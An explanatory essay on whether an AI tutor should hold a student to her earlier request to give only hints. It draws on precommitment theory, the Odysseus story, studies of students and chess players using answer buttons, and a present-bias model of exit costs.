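# Precommitment in AI tutoring: whether an assistant should hold a student to an earlier request to withhold answers

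## What does it mean to ask an assistant to make you work?

Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly. People do it with money, food, cigarettes and alarm clocks, and economists and philosophers have written about it since the 1950s. A student who uses an AI assistant for coursework can do it by asking the assistant in advance to withhold answers. The difficulty arises when the student later asks for an answer.

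Suppose a student named Lena tells an assistant on Sunday to give her only hints on this week's calculus problems, "even if I ask for the answer". On Wednesday at 11 pm, she writes, "just give me the answer". The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier request and her later demand.

### Why neither message simply wins

Obeying the latest message works nearly all the time. If someone asks for a summary in French and then asks for it in English, the new message corrects the old one. But Lena asked for hints and also said what the assistant should do if she later asked for the answer. Under a latest-message rule, asking for the answer cancels that instruction just when it would apply, so it can never have any effect. An assistant that works this way should tell her on Sunday that it can't do what she wants.

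Obeying the first message goes wrong too. By Wednesday, Lena may have found that problem 4 has a misprint that makes it unsolvable, or she may have solved it and only want to compare her result. The instructor may have dropped it from the set. After three evenings of hints, she may also have concluded that she would learn more from one worked solution. If the assistant still follows Sunday's request in these cases, it is holding an adult to a request she made before she had tried the problems and knew what the work would be like.

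*Commitment Contracts*, a review of the economics research by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), contains a simpler version of the puzzle. A runner called Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training session. Before leaving, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. She believes at that point that running is worth the effort, but during the session she will believe it isn't, and without the contract she would walk.

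Does the contract make her better off? Write B for the true benefit of running and C for its true cost, and B₁ and C₁ for what Rachel takes them to be once she is on the road. Two conditions have to hold:

- The penalty has to be big enough to keep her running, so B₁ + 1,000 > C₁. Otherwise she walks anyway and loses the money as well.
- Her belief at the door has to be true, so B > C. If it is false, the contract does its job and she runs ten miles that were not worth running.

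The second condition is the difficult one. Bryan and colleagues point out that it seems natural to think Rachel on the road knows more about how unpleasant running is, since she is feeling it at that moment. Rachel at the door may have forgotten how much it hurts. Her two choices conflict, and they don't show on their own which Rachel is better informed.

Lena wrote both messages, and the timestamps don't show which one she wrote with a better understanding of the problem set. Her later demand is five words long and includes no reason.

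### One person on both sides

A teacher or parent can set up an AI tutor so that it never gives full solutions, and the pupil can't lift that limit because she didn't set it. When she asks the tutor for an answer, the conflict is between her and the adult, and the question is the familiar one of how much say the adult should have over her work.

Lena herself both set the limit and asked the assistant to drop it. Normally, whoever gives an instruction can also withdraw it, which is usually called release. But on Sunday Lena in effect asked the assistant to refuse her a release on Wednesday. That is an odd request to make of a product that ordinarily does what the user says. The teacher's restriction isn't odd in this way, because someone other than the student set it.

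The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people manage themselves with many of the same tricks they use on others. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, likens this to how a parent manages a child or a teacher manages a pupil. The comparison seems right as a description of tactics, since mittens stop a sleeping adult from scratching just as they stop a child. But it doesn't follow that Lena on Sunday has a teacher's authority over Lena on Wednesday. A teacher's authority comes from a job, a school and some knowledge of calculus, so any authority Lena's earlier request has must come from somewhere else.

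### Odysseus and the crew

The standard illustration of precommitment is a story in Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She advises him to plug the crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him to the mast and add more rope if he begs to be untied. Odysseus gives the crew these orders and explains the reason for them. When he hears the song, he longs to hear more and signals for the crew to free him. The men keep rowing, and two of them get up and tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, they take the wax from their ears and untie him.

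Odysseus ordered his crew to ignore his later orders, and Lena gave the assistant roughly the same instruction. Odysseus could have put wax in his own ears and done without the rope, but he wanted to hear the song safely. Lena could likewise keep the assistant closed all week, but then she would get no hints. She needs help from the same assistant that can give her the answers. Both orders also have a natural end, since the crew's lapsed once Odysseus could no longer hear the song and Lena's will lapse when the week's problems are done.

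The most important difference between the assistant and Homer's crew is that the crew hardly had to judge anything. They knew what the Sirens did to people, and with wax in their ears they could hear neither the song nor any argument Odysseus might have made. An assistant reads the student's whole later demand, including any good reason in it, and giving a calculus answer too early does far less harm than releasing Odysseus would have done. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) puts a question to graduate students that fits the assistant better than the crew: "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?"

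In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster notes that Ulysses bound himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. He chose the first limit for himself and, as captain, imposed the second on others. The same difference separates a student's own request from a limit set by a teacher or parent. A school that switches off full solutions for a whole class is imposing a limit, even if some of the pupils would have asked for it.

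### The working vocabulary

A *commitment device* is an arrangement that carries out a precommitment by removing a later option or making it less attractive. In one of Schelling's examples, a sleeper precommits to getting up and puts the alarm clock across the room, so the distance to the clock is the device. Another of his examples is a company dining room that takes lunch orders at 9:30 in the morning, when nobody is hungry, and serves nothing else at lunchtime.

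Whether something counts as a commitment device depends on the motive behind it as well as the terms. For this reason, Bryan and colleagues couldn't open their review with a one-line definition, as they had hoped to. Painting your nails with a bitter varnish to discourage biting is a commitment device, but buying pink polish for the coming month probably isn't, though both settle something about the future. Similarly, a student who asks an assistant for hints because hints are more fun is only stating a preference about how to be taught. Lena's message is a precommitment because it includes the clause "even if I ask for the answer", which shows that she expects to ask and expects that asking will be a mistake.

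Bryan and colleagues place commitment devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. A *hard commitment* is either impossible to break or carries a material penalty, as with a savings account that forfeits its interest if the saver misses a monthly deposit. Breaking a *soft commitment* leads only to discomfort or inconsistency. The review's example is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", which the owner can empty at any time and only feel bad about it. Most everyday commitments seem to be closer to the soft end.

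The *exit cost* is the time, effort, money or embarrassment it takes to escape the limit. For someone who keeps no alcohol in the house, it is the walk to the shop. For Lena, it may be one more typed sentence or the few seconds it takes to open a new chat. The study modes that chatbots offer, which guide students with questions and hints instead of giving answers at once, may be just as easy to escape.

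The *keyholder* is whoever can lift the limit. A smoker who asks a trusted friend to police their cigarettes makes that friend the keyholder. With an AI tutor, the keyholder could be the student, a parent, a school or the assistant, and the choice greatly affects how useful the limit is.

A *Ulysses contract* is an agreement that asks others to hold a person to an earlier decision even if that person later objects. A guest makes one by handing over the car keys at the start of a party and telling the host not to give them back whatever happens. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou counts it among the devices of precommitment but singles it out as particularly controversial. Andreou notes that it comes up mostly in discussions of mental illness, although it is of interest for many cases of temptation. It is controversial because the host must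 refuse a guest who is asking for their own property, whereas putting an alarm clock across the room doesn't require anyone to overrule the sleeper. Lena's earlier request is a very small Ulysses contract, with the assistant as host.

### Where the idea comes from

Two economists arrived at precommitment separately in the mid-1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took the lines about the mast as an epigraph and argued that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally won't stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens, because the weight they give to a burden or pleasure changes as its date approaches. (The usual form of this today is called present bias, meaning extra weight on whatever happens now.) Someone who foresees the reversal can try to "precommit", either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for the future self. Strotz's examples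 range from the phrase "Give me a good kick if I don't" to Strotz's own choice to be paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant losing some interest. Strotz thought people don't precommit far more often because they can't be sure what they will want or what chances will turn up, so they will give something up to keep their options open. For a student who has asked an assistant to withhold answers, a misprint in problem 4 is a small example of the unexpected events that make people reluctant to precommit.

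Schelling approached precommitment through bargaining, where people restrict their own options to influence someone else. In an example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they will pay no more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, the buyer's low offer is believable. But the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer, so the commitment holds only as far as the third party is hard to reach. By that standard, an AI assistant is poorly suited to holding a student to a commitment, because the student who wants to be released is already talking to it.

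The two lines of work took about twenty years to meet. According to the historian of economics Philippe Fontaine, Schelling broke with the US administration, joined a Committee on Substance Abuse and Habitual Behavior, and by the mid-1970s was applying the tactics of international conflict to people struggling with their own habits. Fontaine (2024) argues in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* that this carried the logic of military conflict into the self, which was now seen as two opponents. In 1979 Elster published *Ulysses and the Sirens*, and the story of Ulysses and the mast has been associated with self-binding ever since. The book's title essay tried to give a general account of self-binding, with examples from human and animal behaviour.

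### Facts to find out, and a question they don't settle

Several questions about Lena's case are factual, and experiments and usage records can bear on them. Do limits of this kind help students learn, or at least finish their work? Do they hold, given how easily a student can get out of them and how readily an assistant may give way? And can anyone tell whether a late-night message is a lapse, meaning a demand that comes from passing temptation or fatigue and that the student would not endorse on reflection, or a reconsidered preference based on new information, changed circumstances or a settled change of mind?

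Which of Lena's instructions should count is a moral question that facts alone can't settle. Suppose trials showed that students given only hints did much better in exams. Lena would then have a good reason to stick to her plan, but it wouldn't follow that the assistant may refuse her when she drops it. Exercise is good for people too, but a gym has no right to lock its members in until they finish. Conversely, even if the assistant should honor her earlier request, doing so might achieve nothing, because she could open another window and get the answer there.

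Strotz raised this question at the end of the 1955 paper with the example of a person who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. If we respect people's choices, should we respect the earlier choice or the later one? Strotz thought that the principle of respecting choice gives no answer, because a person over time is in effect many individuals with competing interests. Strotz's practical suggestion was that people can probably decide well for themselves about the future, as long as the dates are not close at hand. That favors Lena's choice on Sunday over the one on Wednesday, though three days is much shorter than the couple of years Strotz had in mind. The suggestion also applies only if the person is not ignorant of future facts, and on Sunday Lena hadn't yet looked at problem 4.

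## What do students do when the answer is one click away?

When Lena wrote her message on Sunday, she was guessing that she would ask for the answer later in the week and that getting it would leave her worse at calculus. Researchers have tested versions of both guesses with real students and found stronger evidence for the first. When a button shows the solution, many students press it, including some who think they shouldn't. Whether the answer hurts them depends a lot on what they were doing when they asked for it.

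### A "See Solution" button in a programming course

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, studied how 885 students in an introductory programming course used a chatbot whose guardrails they could switch off. The students had three short programming tasks in C and the chatbot to help. Under the guardrails, the chatbot was instructed to explain concepts and syntax but never to provide code. Once a student had started a chat, a "See Solution" button switched the guardrails off and produced a full solution with an explanation. The instructors had told the class that they were welcome to use the button.

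Half of the students never pressed the button. Another 18% used it on one task, 18% on two and 14% on all three.

Weaker students used the button more. Kapoor and colleagues grouped students into quartiles by their average on three supervised pen-and-paper exams, and those in the lowest quartile were twice as likely as those in the highest to use the button on every task. Students who used it on all three tasks averaged 66 in the exams, while those who used it twice, once or never averaged 72 or 73. The students who used it every time were probably already struggling. The lab took place in week nine and counted for very little, so it can hardly have changed three exam marks by much, and these figures can't show that the button held anyone back.

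The dates don't support deadline pressure as the reason students used the button. Students in the lowest quartile made 52% of their clicks on the last day, compared with 8% for the top quartile. But students who started on the last day were no more likely to use the button than those who had started most of a week earlier. The share who used it was close to half for every starting date except the first, when it was 35%.

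Afterwards, 839 students explained why they had or hadn't used the button. Those who hadn't mostly said that they learned more by solving the problem themselves, that the hints were enough, or that looking felt like cheating. Among those who had, the most common reason was being stuck or wanting to check their work. Some read the solution and worked backwards from it. Others were short of time, and a few were curious whether the chatbot would get it right. Some simply admitted to being lazy, and one wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy", which is more or less Lena's request addressed to the instructor. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many students gave each reason. (Whether a reason like this can show that a later demand is a lapse is a separate problem, which comes up further on.)

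The one-half figure may be specific to this lab. The guarded chatbot couldn't see the problem statement, so students had to describe the task to get useful hints, whereas the "See Solution" button sent the statement automatically. Some students may therefore have clicked more because the hints were bad than because they lacked self-control. The tasks were also worth only 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little reason to look for answers, but also little reason to care about learning from the tasks.

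### Chess players who knew better

A 12-week experiment with chess-club members comes closer to Lena's situation, because the players wanted to improve and knew how the help was affecting them. Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD ran it with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 players had at least a year of training. About half were 18 or younger, and the players earned $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

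All of them played training games against a chess engine set to their level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, the platform alerted players at critical moments that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed that the move was the best one or showed and explained the one they had missed. The researchers also randomly gave some players a button that revealed the best move whenever they clicked it.

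In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players with only the timed alerts improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, while players who also had the button improved by 30%. Players with the button did better during training games but worse when they had to play without help. They also played 24% fewer training games, so part of the gap probably comes from less practice. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Hamsa Bastani's business school, reports that the gap persisted in follow-up tests some weeks after the training ended.

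Players asked for about five moves per game in the first week and about eleven by the last. They understood the problem, and one said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer in that group. Glessmer reads this as a wish to have the temptation taken away, which seems plausible. But choosing "no tips" would be an overcorrection, since it would presumably also remove the alerts, and players who had only the alerts learned more than twice as much as those with the button.

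Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, which the researchers took as a sign of motivation, still learned less when they had the button, but their loss was smaller. Chess skill did not reduce the loss. The loss came from requests in positions that were hard for the player but within reach. Revealing the move in a trivial position, or in one far beyond the player, had little effect on learning.

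Players in the alerts-only group saw the best move every time they missed it at a critical moment. The difference was that they saw it after committing to a move of their own, so this experiment isn't a case for never showing the answer. Both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, as Glessmer notes, although people who sign up for three months of training may differ from those who don't.

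### What students say they want and what they type

Lena wrote that she wanted hints. How well does a statement like that predict what a student will do an hour or three days later?

Students do rather little when the answer is one click away, if ninth-graders in three German schools are a guide. In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) recruited 106 of them and analysed data from 98. Before preparing for a mathematics exam with a chatbot tutor, the students ticked what they hoped to get from it on a list of eight goals, and most ticked several. About 83% wanted step-by-step examples, 80% wanted tips and strategies, and 70% wanted the tutor to check their understanding. Only 11.8% ticked "just give me the final solutions".

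The researchers then compared the ticks with the chat logs. Ticking a learning goal, such as having concepts explained or understanding checked, didn't predict that a student would ask for that kind of help. Among students who ticked final solutions, however, 46% of requests were for finished work, compared with 19% among everyone else. A stated wish for answers is therefore probably a better guide to what a student will ask for than a stated wish to learn. Still, about three quarters of all requests were for help that left the student some of the work.

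Scores fell from 67.5% before the chat to 56.9% after it, but this is almost no evidence about the tutor, because there was no comparison group and the two tests seem to have covered different material, with linear and quadratic problems before the chat and mathematical modelling after it. The coding of the chats is also provisional, since a language model did it and human experts are still checking a sample. Ticking a box on a form is much weaker than what Lena did, because the student only expresses a hope for the session and doesn't say what should happen if they change their mind.

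University students avoid guidance as well. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations, with 12,650 messages in all, from science, medicine and computing courses. A language model, GPT-5, picked out each point where the AI offered a hint or a leading question and labelled how the student reacted. Kobler and colleagues turned the labels into a resistance score between 0 and 1:

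resistance = (direct demands for the answer + ½ × hints ignored) ÷ hints offered

They report that students ignored the guidance in 49% of their reactions, reworded the question to get around it in 20.8% and asked outright for the answer in 18.3%. Those shares, which add up to about 88%, would give a score of at least 0.43, but the average scores were only about 0.22. The percentages may describe only how students avoided guidance when they did avoid it, or a few long conversations with students who kept resisting may account for much of the total. In either case, the average of about 0.22 is the safer figure to use.

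Two of the tools in this study served the same biochemistry course. One asked guiding questions but gave the answer when pressed, and its resistance score was 0.16. The other asked only questions until the student showed some understanding, and its score was 0.33. The stricter approach may have provoked more resistance, but that tool also came later in the semester, and about 60% of its use fell in one exam week, so students' tiredness could explain some of the difference. Kobler and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone learned more from either tool.

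### What the answer costs on practice problems

Logs show that students ask for answers, but only an experiment with an unaided test can show what the answers cost them.

The best-known study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students during mathematics practice in 2023. Some students used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions, and a third group practised without AI. Compared with that third group, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. This loss largely disappeared with GPT Tutor.

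Students did far better in practice with GPT Tutor, but Bastani and colleagues report that on the exam it only removed a loss, with no gain over students who had worked alone. The hints protected students from the harm of being given answers, but they don't seem to have taught them much that ordinary practice wouldn't have.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) still found harm with GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4. The researchers ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, some of them with an assistant in a sidebar that already had each solution loaded, so that typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without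 penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a measure of giving up.

In the first experiment, people who had practiced with access to the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone. That comparison was flawed because the researchers had dropped anyone who couldn't solve three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest, and the gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%. The gap in skipping shrank to 10% against 7% and was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the unaided group. The evidence that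 the assistant harms performance therefore looks solid, but the evidence that it makes people give up more easily is mixed.

The most relevant numbers for a hints-only request come from inside the second experiment, where Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant:

- 61% had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%.
- 27% had asked for hints or clarification. They solved 76% and skipped 5%.
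- 12% said they hadn't used it. They solved 89% and skipped 7%.

The three groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ask for a hint when they could just get the answer may be more conscientious in ways that a three-question pretest doesn't measure. The hint users also did no better than people who never had an assistant, who solved 77%. The results for GPT Tutor followed the same pattern.

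The participants were paid for a task of about 15 minutes. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so skipping a fraction problem may have been sensible. The researchers also tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### Two experiments where open access helped

In two other experiments, students who could use an AI freely learned more than students who had none. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students in Berlin study a seven-page excerpt from an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then take a multiple-choice test without it. One group had only the text. Another had the text and a GPT-4-based tutor throughout. A third had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. The researchers preregistered the prediction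 that the delay would help by stopping students from relying on the tutor too early.

Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) above the text-only group, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. Students with the delayed tutor scored only 0.13 above the text-only group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between open and delayed access was 0.21 (p = 0.066), which is only suggestive evidence of a difference.

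The prompts help explain why. Students with open access read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, then asked more as they went along. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened. Perhaps they had saved up their questions and read on while still confused.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared open access to AI with no access. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, although that estimate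 is less certain (p = 0.068). The immediate gain is also somewhat uncertain, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. Excluding everyone who admitted to this reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

What students asked for mattered here too. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by whether the AI had worked with them, for example by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them. Students who used it for explanations kept most of their advantage on the test a week later. Those who had it write the essay handed in much better essays on the day, but had no advantage left when they wrote alone a week later. This fits the results on practice problems, but only 9% of users, six or seven people, purely delegated the work. In a version of the paper from July 2026, Contractor and Reyes had put the share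 at 32%. Because the group shrank so much between drafts, its averages shouldn't carry much weight.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What learners were doing | What the researchers compared | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practising maths problems | GPT-4 that gives answers, or no AI | 17% lower grades |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Practising fractions | GPT-5 that gives answers, or no AI | 71% solved, against 77% |
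| The chess experiment | Playing training games | Alerts plus an answer button, or alerts alone | 30% improvement, against 64% |
| Fischer and colleagues | Reading a textbook | Tutor throughout, or after ten minutes | 0.21 SD higher |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and writing an essay | Any AI, or none | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD a week later |

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. In a fraction problem or a chess position, finding the answer is the exercise, so a student who gets it from the assistant skips the part that would have taught them something. A chapter on economics has no single answer to skip to. The students in Berlin could ask the tutor what a term meant, but they still had to understand the chapter themselves to answer the test questions that came later. Writing an essay falls in between, because the AI can either explain the topic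 or write the essay.

The experiments also withheld different things. Fischer and colleagues' delay blocked the whole tutor for ten minutes, including explanations and hints. Lena wants hints from the start and only the answers withheld. Her request is closer to GPT Tutor than to the delay, so the Berlin result isn't really evidence against it. Contractor and Reyes had no hints-only group either. Their results suggest that AI that can give answers is better than no AI for learning a new topic, but they don't show whether AI without answers would be better still.

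For homework, the most important difference is time. Students in Berlin had to stay for the full 25 minutes, and most of those at Middlebury used nearly all of their 35. A student who got something quickly from the AI had nothing better to do with the time saved. At home, Lena can take the answer to problem 4 and go to bed. Contractor and Reyes warn about this, and say their findings don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. In the chess experiment, where players could decide how much to train, those with the button trained less.

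Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments that randomly steered people toward different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners away from letting the AI do the work raised later test scores. The gains ranged from about 0.13 standard deviations for a note-taking requirement to 0.78 for a structured sequence of prompts, with GPT Tutor 0.18 above GPT Base. In the fifth, a tutor with built-in step-by-step support did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice got students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't rise. These results are decent evidence that keeping the learner working helps, but weaker evidence for withholding answers, since GPT Tutor is the only one of the six interventions that Contractor and Reyes describe as withholding them.

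Hints may also weaken self-regulated learning. In a physics experiment with 121 students, *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports that AI-recommended hints lowered a measure of it by 0.48 standard deviations among the top third of students. Recommending workbook answers and explanations lowered it by 0.97, but with about 40 students in that third, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two effects differ. A strong student who gets a hint at every step may stop planning how to solve the problem themselves.

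### When a request for hints only is a good idea

Lena's request, like the runner Rachel's $1,000 contract, can work as intended and still be a mistake if she is wrong about what helps her learn. Students often are wrong about this. Fischer and colleagues asked participants how long one should read before turning to an AI tutor, and the average answer was 16 to 17 minutes out of 25. Students who had to wait ten minutes came closer to that than students with open access, but did worse. At Middlebury, students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, when the true effect was about 4. Fischer's participants were too wary of AI, and the Middlebury students were too hopeful. So sounding studious is no reason to think a student's earlier request is right.

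Lena is a fairly good candidate for hints only. She is practising calculus problems, will presumably have to solve similar ones in an exam without help, and can get a complete answer from an assistant in seconds. Bastani and colleagues found harm in a similar situation. The case for hints only would be even stronger if she tends to procrastinate. In the Berlin experiment, the gains from the tutor appeared among students who reported little procrastination and little desire for distraction, although those comparisons rest on small groups.

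Asking the assistant to withhold answers would make less sense on an evening when a student is reading the chapter, because she should probably ask whatever she likes then. The evidence also gives her little reason to refuse an answer to a problem that is far too hard for her, or to routine algebra she mastered years ago. The chess players lost little by looking at the answer in similar positions.

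Her request is also stricter than the evidence supports. "Only hints, even if I ask for the answer" rules out seeing a solution after an honest attempt, but the players who improved most saw the best move whenever they had tried and missed it. "No answers until I've tried" would have matched those players' condition better. It would also have let her see the answer to problem 4 if she had solved it and only wanted to compare.

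The harm in these studies came from repeated use. The chess players with the button asked for up to eleven moves a game for three months, and participants in the fraction experiments had an assistant for a dozen problems in a row. In the programming course, students who looked at one or two solutions got the same exam marks as students who looked at none. One answer at 11 pm on Wednesday would probably do Lena very little harm. Her request makes sense as protection against a habit of asking, so its value depends on how many more times she would ask.

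## Why would a student want to limit a later choice?

If Lena thinks on Sunday that the calculus is worth doing, she could simply plan to do it on Wednesday. She needs a limit only if she expects to want something else by then, even though the problem set won't have changed. Many computing students described something like this in interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026). They didn't want to use AI, and often thought it was harming their learning, but felt powerless to stop.

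Economists usually explain such reversals by present bias. Their model is simple enough to apply to Lena's week by hand, and it roughly indicates how hard it should be for her to get out of her own limit.

### How a plan reverses itself

Strotz showed that people who keep reviewing their plans will stick to them only if they discount the future at a constant rate, meaning each extra day of delay shrinks a benefit by the same proportion. On both Sunday and Wednesday, a student who discounts this way gives Wednesday's effort the same weight relative to the exam, so impatience alone isn't enough to make them change their plan.

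Most people seem to change their preferences about unpleasant work as it gets closer. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off if asked on April 1.

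The usual model adds a single number to constant discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used this kind of discounting to explain why people might want to tie up their own savings. One way to write it is:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + … + δ^(T−t)u_T)

- t is the day on which the person is deciding, and T is the last day that matters.
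- u_t is how good or bad day t itself is for the person, and u_{t+1} is the same for the day after.
- U_t is the value of the whole plan as the person sees it on day t.
- δ (delta) is ordinary patience. It lies between 0 and 1, and each further day of delay multiplies a benefit or cost by it.
- β (beta) also lies between 0 and 1. It multiplies everything that isn't happening today, whether it is one day away or a hundred.

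With β = 1 this is constant discounting. With β below 1 the person is present-biased.

For Lena, set δ = 1, since a few weeks' delay hardly matters in itself, and β = 0.6. Suppose that working through the problems costs her 10 units of effort on Wednesday and that what she learns is worth 15 later, in the exam. Taking the answers counts as 0. Working is then worth:

- on Sunday, 0.6 × (15 − 10) = +3
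- on Wednesday, −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1

On Sunday, the effort and the exam are both in the future, so β discounts them equally and Lena still prefers to work. On Wednesday, the effort counts in full while the exam is still discounted, so she demands the answer. She has learned nothing new since Sunday, and she wasn't mistaken then.

The reversal happens only for some amounts of effort. If the problems cost her less than 9, Lena would do them on Wednesday without any limit, and if they cost more than 15, she wouldn't want to do them even on Sunday. So two students with the same β may differ in whether they need a limit. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), on students in introductory programming, describes seven who limited their AI use in line with their values and five who used it in ways they thought undermined their learning. Several of the seven had programmed before, while the five were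 mostly beginners. It's tempting to conclude that the five had less self-control. But an exercise that costs an experienced student 8 may cost a beginner 12, and that alone would be enough to separate them. (The five also read the course's AI policy more loosely, so effort is probably not the whole story.)

In the model, a student can also manage without a limit by choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. If Lena is fresher on Saturday morning and the effort of the same problems counts as −8 then, working is worth −8 + 9 = +1 at the time, and she will do them. She needs the assistant to hold her to a limit only if she can't find such a time.

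A student who cared only about today's results would have no use for a limit. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) models such a student, and in that model the teacher has to design tasks that the student won't delegate to AI. Lena cares about what she will know at the exam, so she has a reason to set the limit herself.

### How much should it cost to get out?

If getting out of the commitment lowers Lena's payoff by k at the moment she does it, then on Wednesday she now compares −1 for working with −k for getting out and taking the answer. She works if k is greater than 1.

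Since k is on the same scale as effort, it has to be a bit more than a tenth of the effort the whole problem set takes her. That is a small amount, but typing one more sentence may well take less. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) reports on programming students with personal contracts for how they would use AI. The contracts helped most of them, but some students who valued their own guidelines abandoned them anyway because switching to the easier route took almost no effort, which in the model means their k was close to 0.

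A delay can also discourage a student from reversing an earlier choice. In Laibson's 1997 model, people hold an asset that they must start selling one period before they get the money, so they can't use it for an impulse purchase. An assistant that released answers only the next morning would work in much the same way, because the student couldn't use them to finish sooner that evening. Laibson also suggested that financial innovation may have lowered American savings rates by making money easier to get. Chatbots may have had a similar effect on homework, since a student who once had to wait for a classmate or for office hours can now get an answer in seconds.

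The analysis so far covers a single evening, but the harm in the experiments came from asking repeatedly. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner whose skill and tendency to delegate change together over time. Some starting points lead to lasting skill and others to over-delegation. Adding a penalty to every AI-assisted task affects the learner's choices in the same way as making the AI worse at the task, and more starting points then lead to lasting skill. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a small k could help more over a semester than on any one night.

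### Bad nights

So far, Lena has no reason to keep k small. But suppose that on some Wednesdays she is ill or exhausted, and the effort of doing the same problems is 20. On Sunday, she values working on such a night at 0.6 × (15 − 20) = −3, so she would rather take the answer on those nights.

On the bad night, working is worth −20 + 9 = −11, so she gets out if k is below 11. Judged on Sunday, getting out is worth −0.6k and working is worth −3, so getting out is better only if k is below 5.

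| Exit cost k | Ordinary night (effort 10) | Bad night (effort 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Lena pays k and takes the answer | Lena pays k and takes the answer |
| 1 to 5 | She works | She gets out, and on Sunday she would have agreed |
| 5 to 11 | She works | She gets out, but on Sunday she would have preferred to work |
| Above 11 | She works | She works, though on Sunday she would have preferred a cheap way out |

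The useful range for k is 1 to 5, because the limit holds on ordinary nights and still lets her out for a good reason. Between 5 and 11, escaping can hurt her more than staying. With k = 8, she loses 8 by escaping an evening that would have left her only 5 worse off, so an unbreakable limit would serve her better on bad nights. A limit that is quite hard to escape can therefore be worse than one that is mildly annoying or impossible to escape.

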